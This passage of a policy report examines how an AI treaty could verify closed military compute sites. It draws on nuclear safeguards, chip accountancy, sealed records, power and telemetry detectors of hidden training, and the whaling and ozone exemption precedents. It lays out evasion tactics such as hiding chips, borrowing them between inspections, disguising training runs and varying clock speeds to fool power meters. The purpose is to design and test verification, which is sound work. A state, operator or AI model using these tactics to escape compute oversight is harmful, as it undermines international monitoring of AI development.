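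The AUKUS partners reply that the IAEA has always negotiated safeguards with individual states in confidence. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) denies that anyone will bypass the Board and says that the arrangement will go to the Board for "appropriate action". It does not specify whether that means a vote. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026) also opposes a parallel process among governments.

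China's 2023 summary proposes a sensible test for any exclusion, which is whether it would remain acceptable if the parties changed names, although China is a strategic rival of all three partners and its summaries are not neutral records. South Korea will soon provide a real case for that test. It gave the IAEA formal notice in September that it wanted an arrangement for its own submarines, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). It plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20%, well below weapons grade, but to make the fuel at home, which the argument about imported welded units would not cover.

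VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China objected to the Korean talks at the Board in November and that the United States defended the agency's right to hold them. An AI treaty could avoid this quarrel by stating from the start who approves an exclusion and by what majority. If it left this open, the first exclusion granted to a trusted ally would probably set the terms for less trusted states.

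### Listing the open sites or the closed ones

A state can declare its exclusions by listing either the sites that inspectors may visit, with all others closed, or the closed sites, with all others open.

India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, agreed in 2006 to separate its civil and military nuclear facilities in return for access to nuclear trade. Its separation plan offered to place 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors, including those under construction, under IAEA safeguards in stages up to 2014. India alone decided which facilities were civilian, and it reserved the right to decide this for future reactors. The plan left out any facility inside a larger complex of strategic importance, even if the facility itself did no strategic work.

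The arrangement opened more reactors to inspection than the four previously under safeguards. But a state that builds a new facility under such a plan can leave it off the list of open sites without breaking any rule. If a treaty lists the closed sites instead, inspectors can demand to enter any large data center they find that is not listed, and an operator who refuses is in breach. The state then has a reason to declare its secret sites, because declaration is the only lawful way to keep them closed.

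India's method caused less uncertainty than it might have because power reactors are large, few and publicly known. With 14 of the 22 reactors included, anyone could identify the eight that stayed outside. The same approach would work for AI chips only if somebody knew the total number of chips.

### The chip balance

Nuclear inspectors use a similar subtraction, called material accountancy. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA concludes its checks by stating the "material unaccounted for" in each area over a given period, along with the margin of error. An AI treaty body could do the same for a country's chips, starting, for example, from sales and customs records that show one million H100-equivalents.

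| Where the chips are | Number |
|---|---|
| At sites open to inspectors | 930,000 |
| At declared excluded sites | 50,000 |
| Retired | 10,000 |
| Unexplained | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 |

At 40% utilization, the 10,000 unexplained chips could perform about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is more than California's threshold. If the country had not declared its excluded sites, 60,000 chips would be unexplained, and they could perform about 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Other countries could not tell a lawful secret site from an unlawful one. Declaration makes a hidden site easier to notice because chips at lawful secret sites no longer count as unexplained.

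The accuracy the balance needs depends on the training limit. About 790 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, so to enforce that limit the treaty body would have to account for all but 0.08% of the million chips. It could lose track of about 0.8% for a limit of 10^26, and about 8% for 10^27. Current public records are far less complete than the stricter limits require. Koopmanschap and Barten's count leaves about 22% of the world's leading AI chips without a known owner, although a treaty body with access to manufacturers' sales records should be able to trace more of them.

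A state could also hide chips while keeping its declared totals in balance. It could report 10,000 chips as retired and move them to a secret building, so inspectors should watch retired chips being destroyed and check their serial numbers. Or it could declare 50,000 chips at an excluded site that holds only 40,000 and keep the other 10,000 elsewhere. Nobody outside would notice unless inspectors had counted the chips as they entered the site.

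Counting chips as they enter a site is a modest demand, because new chips hold no secrets before the ministry uses them. Australia's talks with the IAEA cover the equivalent step of verifying nuclear material before it enters the arrangement. Inspectors could record the chips' serial numbers in a warehouse, seal the crates and watch them enter the site. They could count again when chips left, after the ministry had wiped or removed any storage. For chips already inside when the treaty began, the treaty body would have to rely on purchase records and estimates from power use.

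If inspectors count chips only once a year, an operator could borrow 10,000 from open sites for 90 days, use them to perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and return them before the next count. Unannounced counts or seals on the racks would make this risky.

None of this shows what the 50,000 declared chips are doing, and they could perform about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A chip balance helps to find hidden sites, but for a relabeled site on the list, it mainly supports other rules. A compute allowance is useless without a verified total, and an expiry date is more useful if the treaty body knows which chips should come back under the treaty.

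### Expiry dates and reviews

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, ends an exclusion when the military use ends. For a submarine with a reactor that never needs new fuel, that could take decades. A data center could do some military work for as long as it stands, and its owner could replace the chips every few years, so under the same rule its exclusion might never end. An AI treaty would therefore need to set an expiry date for exclusions.

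A sunset clause and a review clause can lead to the same discussion, but they favor different sides when the parties disagree. Under a review clause, a state with a closed site can keep it closed by withholding its consent. Under a sunset clause, the state has to win the others' agreement or meet whatever conditions the treaty sets for renewal.

A list can become outdated when changing it requires agreement. The Council left the EU's 1958 list of military products unchanged as microchips, satellites and the internet spread, because amending it requires a unanimous vote.

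The list survived because its categories were broad and lawyers interpreted them broadly. "Electronic equipment for military use" can cover many things that hadn't been invented in 1958. The EU's 2009 directive on defense procurement tells governments to read the list in light of changing technology. That may be reasonable for a list of weapons, but in an AI treaty it would let each state extend its own exclusions without asking anyone. A category such as "computers for intelligence analysis" might cover a few hundred chips when the parties sign and several hundred thousand ten years later.

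If a sunset clause applies to buildings, a state could evade it by letting the exclusion of one site lapse, moving the chips to a second site and starting a new exclusion there with a later expiry date. Attaching the time limit to the chips would prevent this. Inspectors would already have the serial numbers from the chip balance, and a chip that had spent two years in excluded sites would have to return to inspection wherever it was. A chip that lasts four years would then spend at least half its life under inspection.

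Returning a chip to inspection is somewhat inconvenient for a ministry, because it has to move its work and clear the machine. A company training a commercial model would hardly notice, because the training would finish long before the chips were due back.

### Sealed records

A 90-day training run can begin just after an annual review and end nine months before the next one. When inspectors enter the site, they may find wiped chips, an empty hall or a genuine military workload. An expiry date therefore deters cheating only if the site keeps records of its earlier work that inspectors can check.

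The network device described earlier could produce such sealed records. It would send the digital fingerprints to the treaty body as the work proceeded, while the encrypted records stayed at the site. The random checks would begin only after the exclusion ended.

Random checks would find a large run fairly easily. A run that occupied a whole site for 90 days would make up about 12% of a two-year record. If the operator had misdescribed the run and every check of that period revealed this, 23 checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. With a four-year exclusion, the same run would make up about 6% of the record, and inspectors would need 48 checks for the same chance.

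Storage is not a serious obstacle. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so daily copies over 90 days would fill 180 terabytes, or about nine large hard drives. The agency that reads a billion messages a day, each 500 tokens long, would produce about two terabytes of input daily at four bytes per token. Storing two years of that input would cost much less than the agency's chips.

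Getting accurate records in the first place is harder. A fingerprint proves that nobody altered a record after depositing it, but not that the record was accurate. An operator could write a false log of harmless jobs every evening and send the treaty body a valid fingerprint of it. The device must therefore capture the traffic itself, and inspectors must install it before the site closes. Until such devices are reliable, records would consist mainly of power readings and the operator's own logs, and expiry would deter much less.

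Some secrets also last longer than an exclusion. A list of the people whose messages an agency was reading two years ago may still endanger its sources. Privacy laws may also require the agency to delete messages it has no reason to keep. The treaty could require a narrower record, such as how many chips worked together, how much data they exchanged and when they saved copies of a model. Conventional training leaves a recognizable pattern in such a record. This would protect the messages, but inspectors would have weaker evidence because they could not rerun the calculations.

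If an operator claims that a fire destroyed its records, the treaty body will be unable to tell an accident from a cover-up. The treaty could require a second encrypted copy at another site and end the exclusion if both copies disappeared. It could also treat missing records as a breach in themselves, so that other states would not have to prove what the records contained.

Delay weakens the penalty, too. In the earlier example, with a gain of 100, a cost of 20 and a penalty of 200, a detection probability above 0.4 deters cheating. Suppose leaders discount a penalty by 20% for each year it is delayed. If the check comes two years later, the penalty counts as only 128 to them, and the required probability rises to 0.625. By then, the company would also have earned most of what it could from its model. Checking a sample of records every three months would lower the required probability to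 about 0.42, but the ministry would have to reveal much more recent material.

### An allowance that shrinks

Time limits also matter for the compute allowance, because a fixed number of chips can train a better model each year as developers improve their algorithms and data. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, only a ninth as much is needed after two years. An allowance of 7,900 chips would then have to fall to about 880 to permit no more than it did at the start.

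*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table applies these figures to the allowance.

| Time for required compute to halve | Yearly reduction | Equivalent allowance after two years |
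|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | About 2,400 chips |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | About 990 chips |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | About 280 chips |

A later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), found that much of the improvement depended on scale, and that small models had gained far less than earlier estimates implied. A closed site under an allowance could train only fairly small models, so a threefold yearly cut might be stricter than necessary. But both papers measure how well a model predicts text, which may not capture later gains from training models to reason.

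A treaty could write a default cut into the text and let a technical committee adjust it within limits, for example between a halving and a fivefold reduction each year. If the committee could not agree, the default would apply. The number would therefore change without the unanimous vote needed to amend the 1958 list.

A shrinking allowance would affect some secret work more than others. The agency that needs 2,900 chips to read its messages might manage with about 320 after two years if smaller models could do the job equally well, so an allowance of 880 would be plenty. It would run short if the number of messages grew quickly. Warhead simulations gain nothing from better language models, so a weapons laboratory would lose capacity every year. The laboratory would have a fair claim to a separate rule for machines that run simulations, with some check that they were not training models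 instead.

### Renewal by habit

States might routinely renew every exclusion, so that none ever expired under the sunset clause. The United States and China would both have closed sites, and each could approve the other's in return for approval of its own. Diplomats with many exclusions to consider might also renew them all in one vote.

American surveillance law only partly supports the worry that renewal becomes routine. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the government demand business records in security investigations, was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it repeatedly. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was relying on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. At the next expiry date, in June 2015, Congress renewed the power but ended the bulk collection, and in March 2020 it let the power lapse. Expiry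 did little by itself for more than a decade, but once there was evidence of overreach, opponents could end the power by blocking its renewal instead of assembling a majority to repeal the law.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well review would work under a treaty. Some members of Congress wanted the program to end, and Congress could discuss press reports and a leaked court order, while a treaty council might have only chip counts and suspicions.

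Renewal should depend on conditions more than on votes. A state could keep its exclusion for another two years if it had filed a new declaration, its chip count matched that declaration, it had stayed within its reduced allowance, and a sample of its sealed records had passed inspection. Even governments that renewed by habit would have to allow these checks each time. Automatic renewal for states that met the conditions would also protect honest ministries, because a rival could not block a site's exclusion to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

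A state that failed a condition would need some time to remove its secrets before inspectors entered. Sixty days might be enough to move data and staff, but would also be enough to finish a training run. The treaty could require the operator to disconnect the links between groups of chips on the first day, let inspectors confirm this from the cable junctions, and keep the sealed records in place while the ministry moved out.

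## Whether outsiders can tell military from commercial training

A treaty can require a closed site to do only or mostly military work, but neither rule restrains anyone unless outsiders can check it. Inspectors would need to establish how much computing took place, whether it was training or inference, and whom it was for. Researchers have recently made rapid progress in telling training from inference, but have also found that the amount of computing is harder to measure than it looks. Their methods do not identify the customer, which a purpose test depends on.

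### How much computing took place

Every calculation uses electricity, so a power meter on the cable into a data center seems to measure computation in a way that the operator can't falsify. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). They assumed that the inspector had a perfect meter and knew the number format of the declared work, and asked how much extra work an operator could do before the site's energy use looked too high for the declared work alone.

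An operator can hide a great deal of computation from an energy meter, because the energy used per operation varies with things the operator controls and the meter does not measure, such as the chip's clock speed. The paper expresses hidden work as a fraction of what the machine could compute at full speed in the declared number format. In a test on real chips, the declared work took up about 0.22 of that capacity and the hidden work 0.41. A site that reported only military work could therefore pass this check while about two-thirds of its operations were something else. The theoretical worst case is 1.16, which is above 1 because hidden work can use a faster format than the declared work. The worst case falls to 0.66 if the hidden work has to use the 16-bit numbers typical of large training runs.

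Further checks and assumptions bring the figure down to 0.059. Inspectors would have to rerun the declared work on their own chips and know the clock speed of the operator's chips, which no deployable method can yet determine. They would also have to assume that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads that the researchers measured.

The paper makes no claim about whole sites. If its fractions applied to the example site, 0.41 of capacity would be about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, roughly what the trillion-parameter training run needs. Even 0.059 would be about 4.6 × 10^25 operations, more than four times the EU threshold. A power meter alone is therefore too imprecise to enforce a workload share test.

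*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters inside chips that would record clock cycles or other signs of activity. These would measure computing more directly than electricity use does, but the operator holds the chip and could tamper with the meter. Nobody has yet built the tamper-resistant hardware needed to make such records trustworthy.

### Training or inference

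Training has two phases that inference lacks. The chips work backward through the model's calculations to find how to improve it, then update its weights. These phases leave a pattern in the chips' electricity use.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this pattern with a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and tested their software on models not used to build it. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. They then disguised the training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28% to 69%.

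In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect hidden training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use. They ran 162 workloads on nine chip models and, over five rounds, alternately improved the methods of disguising training and the detector. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect than training on one. The method depends on genuine readings, so it too needs tamper-resistant hardware.

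Both of these detectors learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that instead uses a reference recording of an operator's declared work and flags anything that looks different. Over a day of monitoring one H200, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes that were scored, typically within three seconds. Its performance depends heavily on the reference recording. With one badly constructed reference, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so an inspector would have had no warning of the failure. Inspectors can guard against some such failures by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor flags it.

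A treaty body could not easily put a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) considered detecting training with a single power meter for a whole facility. When thousands of chips train one model, they all compute at the same time and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The researchers tested their detector on simulated data because they had no measurements from a real facility.

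| Method | Tested on | Main result | Training caught under the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the power cable | One chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| The chip's own readings | Nine chip models, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
| Comparison with recorded work | One chip | At most 0.6% false alarms | At least 99.9% |
| Facility power meter | Simulation | At least 96% of undisguised training caught | 87% of runs within a day |

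These results are better than some specialists expected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that classifying workloads by power use would probably be difficult against a determined state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. But nobody has shown that the methods work on thousands of real chips, and each study tested only the disguises its researchers thought of. It is also uncertain how much extra computing a state would need to hide its training. In the facility study, the most effective disguise needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model, but the researchers measured this on a model with only 30 million parameters.

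Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that contained no training. At that rate, if the example site ran only inference, about 3,000 of its 100,000 chips would be wrongly flagged at any moment. Inspectors could ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands of chips flagged together for days. This would work well if the errors were independent, but chips running the same software might all trigger the same false alarm.

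Inspectors could also check network traffic. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026), which recorded AI workloads on a Swiss supercomputer and a Microsoft cluster, found that inference sends data in shorter bursts and smaller messages than training. *LLMPrism* (2025) uses about a minute of traffic to identify which chips are working on the same training job, since only those chips communicate with one another. An inspector could use this to count the chips in a run. However, it was designed to help cloud companies diagnose slow training, not to catch customers who are hiding something. Such checks also depend on what the equipment records. At the cluster described in *SAKURAONE* (2026), the network switches recorded only total traffic, which the operators could not divide among the jobs running at the time.

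The difference between training and inference, which all these methods look for, may be shrinking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two could become harder to separate as their designs converge. Developers already spend much of their training compute having a model write answers, which they grade and use to improve it. Most of that work is technically inference, although its purpose is training.

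A purpose test lets an excluded military site train models, so inspectors learn nothing new when an alarm detects training there. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their facility study. Where a site may lawfully do some training, their detector also picks up that training, and it can't identify which run it has found or measure the run's size.

### Why the customer is harder to identify

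Suppose the example site trains the trillion-parameter model for an air force, and an identical site trains one for a bank. Both runs need the same amount of computing, follow the same pattern over time and send the same traffic between chips. Reading the training data might not distinguish them either, because both customers want a model that writes well and has broad knowledge, and both would start with the same public text.

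Military and intelligence users often adopt a model only after it has been trained. In 2024 Microsoft gave American intelligence agencies a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet, more than a year after GPT-4 went on sale to the public. The same year, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the army had adapted Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, for military intelligence work. Meta had not approved this use and would not have known about it when it trained the model. In June 2025 Anthropic announced special versions of its Claude models for American national security agencies.

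A developer can also lose a government customer after training a model. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over the company's limits on using them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If a treaty had classed Claude's training as military because of Anthropic's defense contract, the order would have weakened the reason for that classification long after the training ended.

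Outsiders can infer little about the purpose of a training run from the size of a contract. A month before the Pentagon's awards of July 2025, OpenAI said its revenue was running at $10 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been 2% of OpenAI's revenue. For Google's parent company, which took in about $350 billion in 2024, it would have been less than 0.1%. OpenAI has grown quickly since, so an award of that size would now be an even smaller share of its revenue.

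Yet the same $200 million could pay for nearly all of one training run. At the earlier chip price, 90 days on the whole example site cost about $190 million before electricity. If a defense ministry covered that, the developer could truthfully call the run a military project, even though the company as a whole remained almost entirely commercial. Inspectors would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they looked at the company's accounts or the project's budget.

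Physical measurements can help outsiders check some military work. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector can distinguish AI from other computing, so a similar device might confirm that a weapons laboratory was running simulations rather than training a model. The device would need separate tests on the El Capitan supercomputer, which does not use Nvidia chips.

A sensor that could identify the customer would have to reveal something about the content of the work. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used power and similar signals to recover the design and weights of AI models, and have reconstructed users' text from other traces of a model's activity. But a defense ministry could not accept a device that read its text, because the exclusion exists to prevent that. The sensors it could accept would not show whether the work was military or commercial.

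### Indirect signs of purpose

Inspectors could instead look at the circumstances of a site. A sign is useful if real military sites usually show it and a commercial developer would find it expensive to imitate.

| Sign | Cost of faking it | Would a real military site show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Government funding | Low if the government cooperates, and the company may even profit | Yes |
| Government ownership | High for a company alone, low for a government willing to buy or lease the building | Often, though private contractors run some sites |
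| Staff with security clearances | A few million dollars, delay and the loss of some foreign engineers | Yes |
| Isolation from outside networks | Low during training, high once the site has to serve customers | Usually |
| No commercial product afterward | The income from selling the model | Yes, unless companies may later sell a version |

Security clearances cost little compared with the computing. If vetting cost $10,000 a person, a site with 500 staff would spend $5 million, less than 3% of the chip cost of a 90-day run. Losing foreign engineers could hurt the company more, but it might need only a small cleared team at the closed site and could let everyone else work on the design elsewhere.

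Signs that are easy to copy, such as isolation from outside networks, do little to help inspectors tell a real military site from a commercial one relabeled as military. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a site is relabeled. If 95% of real military sites and 80% of relabeled ones are isolated, finding that the site is isolated lowers their estimate only to about 9%. A commercial product that seems to come from the site would be much stronger evidence, but it would appear only after the training was over. If such products appear for 50% of relabeled sites and 2% of real ones, finding one would raise the estimate from 10% to about 74%.

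Inspectors can learn more from a site's isolation if they control its outgoing connection. A trillion-parameter model of two terabytes would take under three minutes to transfer at 100 gigabits per second, but about 18 days at 10 megabits per second. An intelligence site that sends out only written reports could work with the slower connection, but it would be too slow for a developer that wanted to deliver models or serve the public.

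Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a gateway that could support such a rule by applying the fingerprint method described earlier to everything entering or leaving a data center. They have not built a demonstration device, but they expect it to take a small team of engineers a few months. The gateway does not classify workloads, and somebody would still have to make sure nobody carried the model out on a disk. A real military site might also have a good reason to send out large models, for example to other bases.

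The people at a site probably know best who they work for. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices a scheme needs and how loyal they are. If 200 people knew that a military label was false, and each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 63%. With 20 people, it would be about 10%. But staff with clearances may face prison for describing their work to foreigners, so the secrecy that makes a site look military also makes witnesses less likely to come forward.

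### Tracing a product back to its training

If a treaty required every large commercial model to come from an inspected training run, inspectors could start with the model and work backward to the run. Baker and colleagues treat this as one part of verification, establishing that a developer trained a model as it claims. The developer would save copies of the model during training. Inspectors would choose two successive copies, rerun the training between them on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the first copy turns into the second.

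For a very large model, the rerun takes a lot of storage and computing. If the example site saved a copy every hour for 90 days, the weights alone would fill about 4.3 petabytes. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need about 100 hours to repeat one hour of work by 100,000 chips, so inspectors could check about 20 of the 2,160 hours in three months. That might expose a largely invented record but could easily miss a short false section. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to pass such a partial rerun is an open problem.

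Inspectors would have to check that the public is using the model declared in the record. Many companies let customers send questions to a model but never release its weights. Inspectors could run a sample of customers' past questions through the declared model in a trusted facility and compare its answers with those the customers received. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change an answer, so inspectors would also need a rule for how close a match must be.

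A model without a valid record would show that the company had broken the tracing rule, but not whether the training took place at an excluded site, at a hidden one or abroad. Models finished before the treaty would need a separate register, since otherwise a company could pass off a new model as an old one.

A record can be accurate for every hour it lists and still omit the most valuable step, as with the smaller model trained on a secret model's writing. An unusually capable model might arouse suspicion, but its developer could credit better algorithms. Under the estimates of algorithmic progress used earlier, the compute needed for a given performance could fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 in a year, so a year of progress could explain a model that seemed to have had three times its declared compute.

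### A blind trial

Governments could find out how much of this works before writing a treaty that relies on it. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for outside teams that try to defeat the methods. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their facility meter on many real chips but do not yet have the equipment.

A convincing trial would take place at working data centers, with inspectors unaware of which workloads were running. An independent organizer would choose a mix of training, inference and non-AI work, including small training runs that the treaty would allow. A separate team would try to disguise some of the large runs and earn a reward for each one the inspectors missed. The inspectors would receive only the measurements a treaty might give them.

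If the trial included 60 hidden runs, each lasting one day on 1,000 chips, the computing would cost about $1.3 million before electricity at the earlier chip price. If the inspectors caught all 60, the organizers could be 95% confident that the true detection rate against those disguises was above 95%.

Testing for false alarms would take longer. If a site did 60 days of honest work without setting off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5% a day, or about 18 false accusations a year at each site. To show that a site would face fewer than one a year, inspectors would have to watch about 1,100 days of honest work without a false alarm. They could do this in two months by watching 18 sites at once.

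The trial should separately test whether inspectors can identify a training run's purpose. The organizer could arrange 60 pairs of runs, with one run in each pair for a defense ministry and the other for a commercial customer, both using the same code and the same kind of general data. Inspectors would first try to tell them apart from physical measurements alone. Guessing would give about 30 correct answers, and inspectors would need at least 37 before luck became an unlikely explanation. They could then try again with contracts, staff records and network plans, after the opposing team had tried to make the commercial runs look military.

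## What happened when other regimes exempted a purpose or set a threshold

A blind trial would measure how well inspectors can detect relabeling, but not how often states and companies would attempt it. Nobody has data on such attempts for AI, but there are long records of how people responded to an exemption or a numerical threshold under three older rules. The international whaling convention exempts scientific research, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer exempts pest control for traded goods, and French labor law exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees from many duties.

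### Whaling for research

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets each government license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the numbers and conditions as it "thinks fit" and must report each permit to the International Whaling Commission, the convention's governing body. Permit holders may sell the meat.

Governments made little use of this exemption while they could hunt commercially. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* counts 840 whales that Japan killed under research permits in the 31 years before the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected to the moratorium when the Commission adopted it in 1982, withdrew the objection in 1986 and began a research program in the Antarctic the following season. The Animal Welfare Institute, which like WWF is a critic of the hunt, attributes the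 withdrawal to American pressure. The Commission's *Total catches* shows that Japan killed about 17,600 whales under research permits between 1987 and 2019, roughly 12,100 in the Antarctic and the rest in the North Pacific. The average rose from about 27 whales a year before the moratorium to about 550 after it.

The same catch records partly support Japan. Japan killed 1,941 minke whales in each of its last two commercial seasons in the Antarctic, and 273 in its first research season. Even if all the research whaling had been disguised commercial hunting, it would have replaced only about 14% of the earlier Antarctic catch at first, and 45% at its peak in 2005/06.

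Japan also had a scientific case. The moratorium rested partly on uncertainty about how many whales there were, and Japan presented its first program as a way to estimate the stock and settle the disagreement. It argued before the International Court of Justice that the government issuing a permit is best placed to judge the research, and that scientists commonly sell fish to pay for fisheries research. It also said that commercial whalers choose large animals of valuable species, whereas its researchers sampled at random.

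Iceland, Norway and South Korea have also issued research permits since the moratorium, but Japan killed about 95% of the whales taken under such permits. Norway had less need of the exemption because it kept its objection to the moratorium and openly hunts commercially. Most parties to the convention never used the research exemption. The average rate of abuse across all parties would therefore be low, but it would be almost no guide to the behavior of Japan, the one country with a large whaling fleet and no other lawful way to use it in the Antarctic.

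### How the Court tested Japan's purpose

Australia sued in 2010 over JARPA II, the larger Antarctic program that Japan started in 2005. Japan at first argued that judges could ask only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable. The Court held that a government has discretion to refuse a permit or attach conditions, but that whether the whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

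In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice applied a two-step test. It asked whether Japan's whaling program involved scientific research, and then whether the program's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The Court declined to define scientific research or to rank Japan's aims by importance. Neither the sale of whale meat nor the private motives of officials disqualified the program, but Japan could not fund the research by killing more whales than the research required.

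| What the Court examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| Sample sizes | The minke target roughly doubled to 850, and Japan added 50 fin and 50 humpback whales, although the aims overlapped considerably with those of the earlier program |
| Planned and actual catch | Japan killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons, no humpbacks, and as few as 103 minke whales in a season, yet left its aims and targets unchanged |
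| Other methods | No evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal research could replace some of the killing |
| Duration | No end date |
| Scientific output | Two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the program's aims, after about 3,600 minke whales |
| Cooperation | Little coordination with related research elsewhere |

The Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. Judge Owada, one of the dissenters, thought the majority had misunderstood the basic character of the convention. The majority accepted that JARPA II involved broadly scientific activities, but the program failed the test because its scale went beyond what those activities could justify.

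That reasoning would suit a data center with a real defense contract. Like the EU ruling on the Finnish army's turntable, it relies on observable features instead of the owner's intentions. Suppose an intelligence agency says it keeps a site closed so that it can read a billion messages a day, which would take about 2,900 chips by the earlier estimate. If the site holds 50,000, a tribunal could ask what the other 47,100 are for without deciding whether reading the messages was worthwhile.

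However, the tribunal would need a plan to compare with the facts. The judges in the whaling case had an unusually good one, because Japan had published its aims, its target for each species and the method it used to set those targets. The Court found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the program for review in advance. Japan's reporting supplied much of the evidence of misuse, though it did not prevent it. A defense ministry would resist publishing a similar plan, but it might deposit a sealed one stating how many chips a job needs and for how long.

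The case took 46 months from filing to judgment, and Japan kept whaling throughout. A closed AI site could complete fifteen consecutive 90-day training runs in that time.

### What Japan did next

Japan obeyed the order and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014/15 season. It then started a new program there with a target of 333 minke whales a season, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the hunts. The new program left out fin and humpback whales and had an end date. An expert panel convened by the Commission said Japan had not shown that it needed to kill whales for the program, but the panel could only advise.

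| Antarctic seasons | Whales planned per season | Whales killed per season |
|---|---|---|
| 1987/88 to 2004/05 | 300, later about 400 | About 380 on average |
| 2005/06 to 2013/14 | About 950 | About 435 on average, and 103 and 251 in the last two seasons |
| 2014/15 | None | 0 |
| 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 333 | 333 to 335 |

Under the new program, the gap between planned and actual catches, which had counted against Japan in court, disappeared. Yet Japan killed more whales in each season of that program than in either of the last two seasons before the judgment, when protest ships had disrupted the hunt. Once a court has said which facts it considers, a government can design its next program around them.

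Japan also made another lawsuit less likely. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about living marine resources from the cases that other states can bring against it at the Court. In 2019 it left the whaling convention, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Its total catch fell from about 640 whales in the 2018 seasons to 307 in 2020. This drop is some evidence against the view that research whaling was only commercial hunting under another name, but critics can answer that subsidies had kept the research fleet larger than the market for whale meat would support.

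The Court therefore enforced the purpose wording in Article VIII, but only after 27 years and only because Japan had accepted its jurisdiction. An AI treaty could require states to accept a court's jurisdiction as a condition of using the exclusion. A state that withdrew its consent would then lose the right to keep sites closed, though the treaty could not stop it from leaving.

### The fumigant that stayed in use

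Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, stored crops and timber, also damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, but the Ozone Secretariat lists three exemptions: use as a raw material for other chemicals, uses that the parties approve as critical, and quarantine and pre-shipment use. Quarantine treatments stop regulated pests from spreading to new areas, and pre-shipment treatments prepare exports to meet official requirements. A grower who could no longer use methyl bromide to fumigate a field would therefore have a reason to describe the work as quarantine.

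The Protocol's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) puts the amount phased out at about 62,000 tonnes over 30 years. Exempt use stayed near 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades, and 17 countries accounted for about 94% of it (Ozone Secretariat, 2023). If growers had moved only a tenth of the 62,000 tonnes into the exempt category, exempt use would have risen by more than 60%. The figures show no rise close to that, so growers probably did not relabel their use on a large scale.

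Exempt use did grow as a share of the total. It was about a seventh before the phase-out. The Ozone Secretariat (2018) later compared about 11,000 tonnes of exempt use with 500 tonnes of controlled use, and by 2024 controlled use was below 40 tonnes (Ozone Secretariat, 2024). Military computing under an AI treaty could follow the same path without any cheating. If the treaty capped commercial training but let military training grow, closed military sites would account for a growing share of large-scale training.

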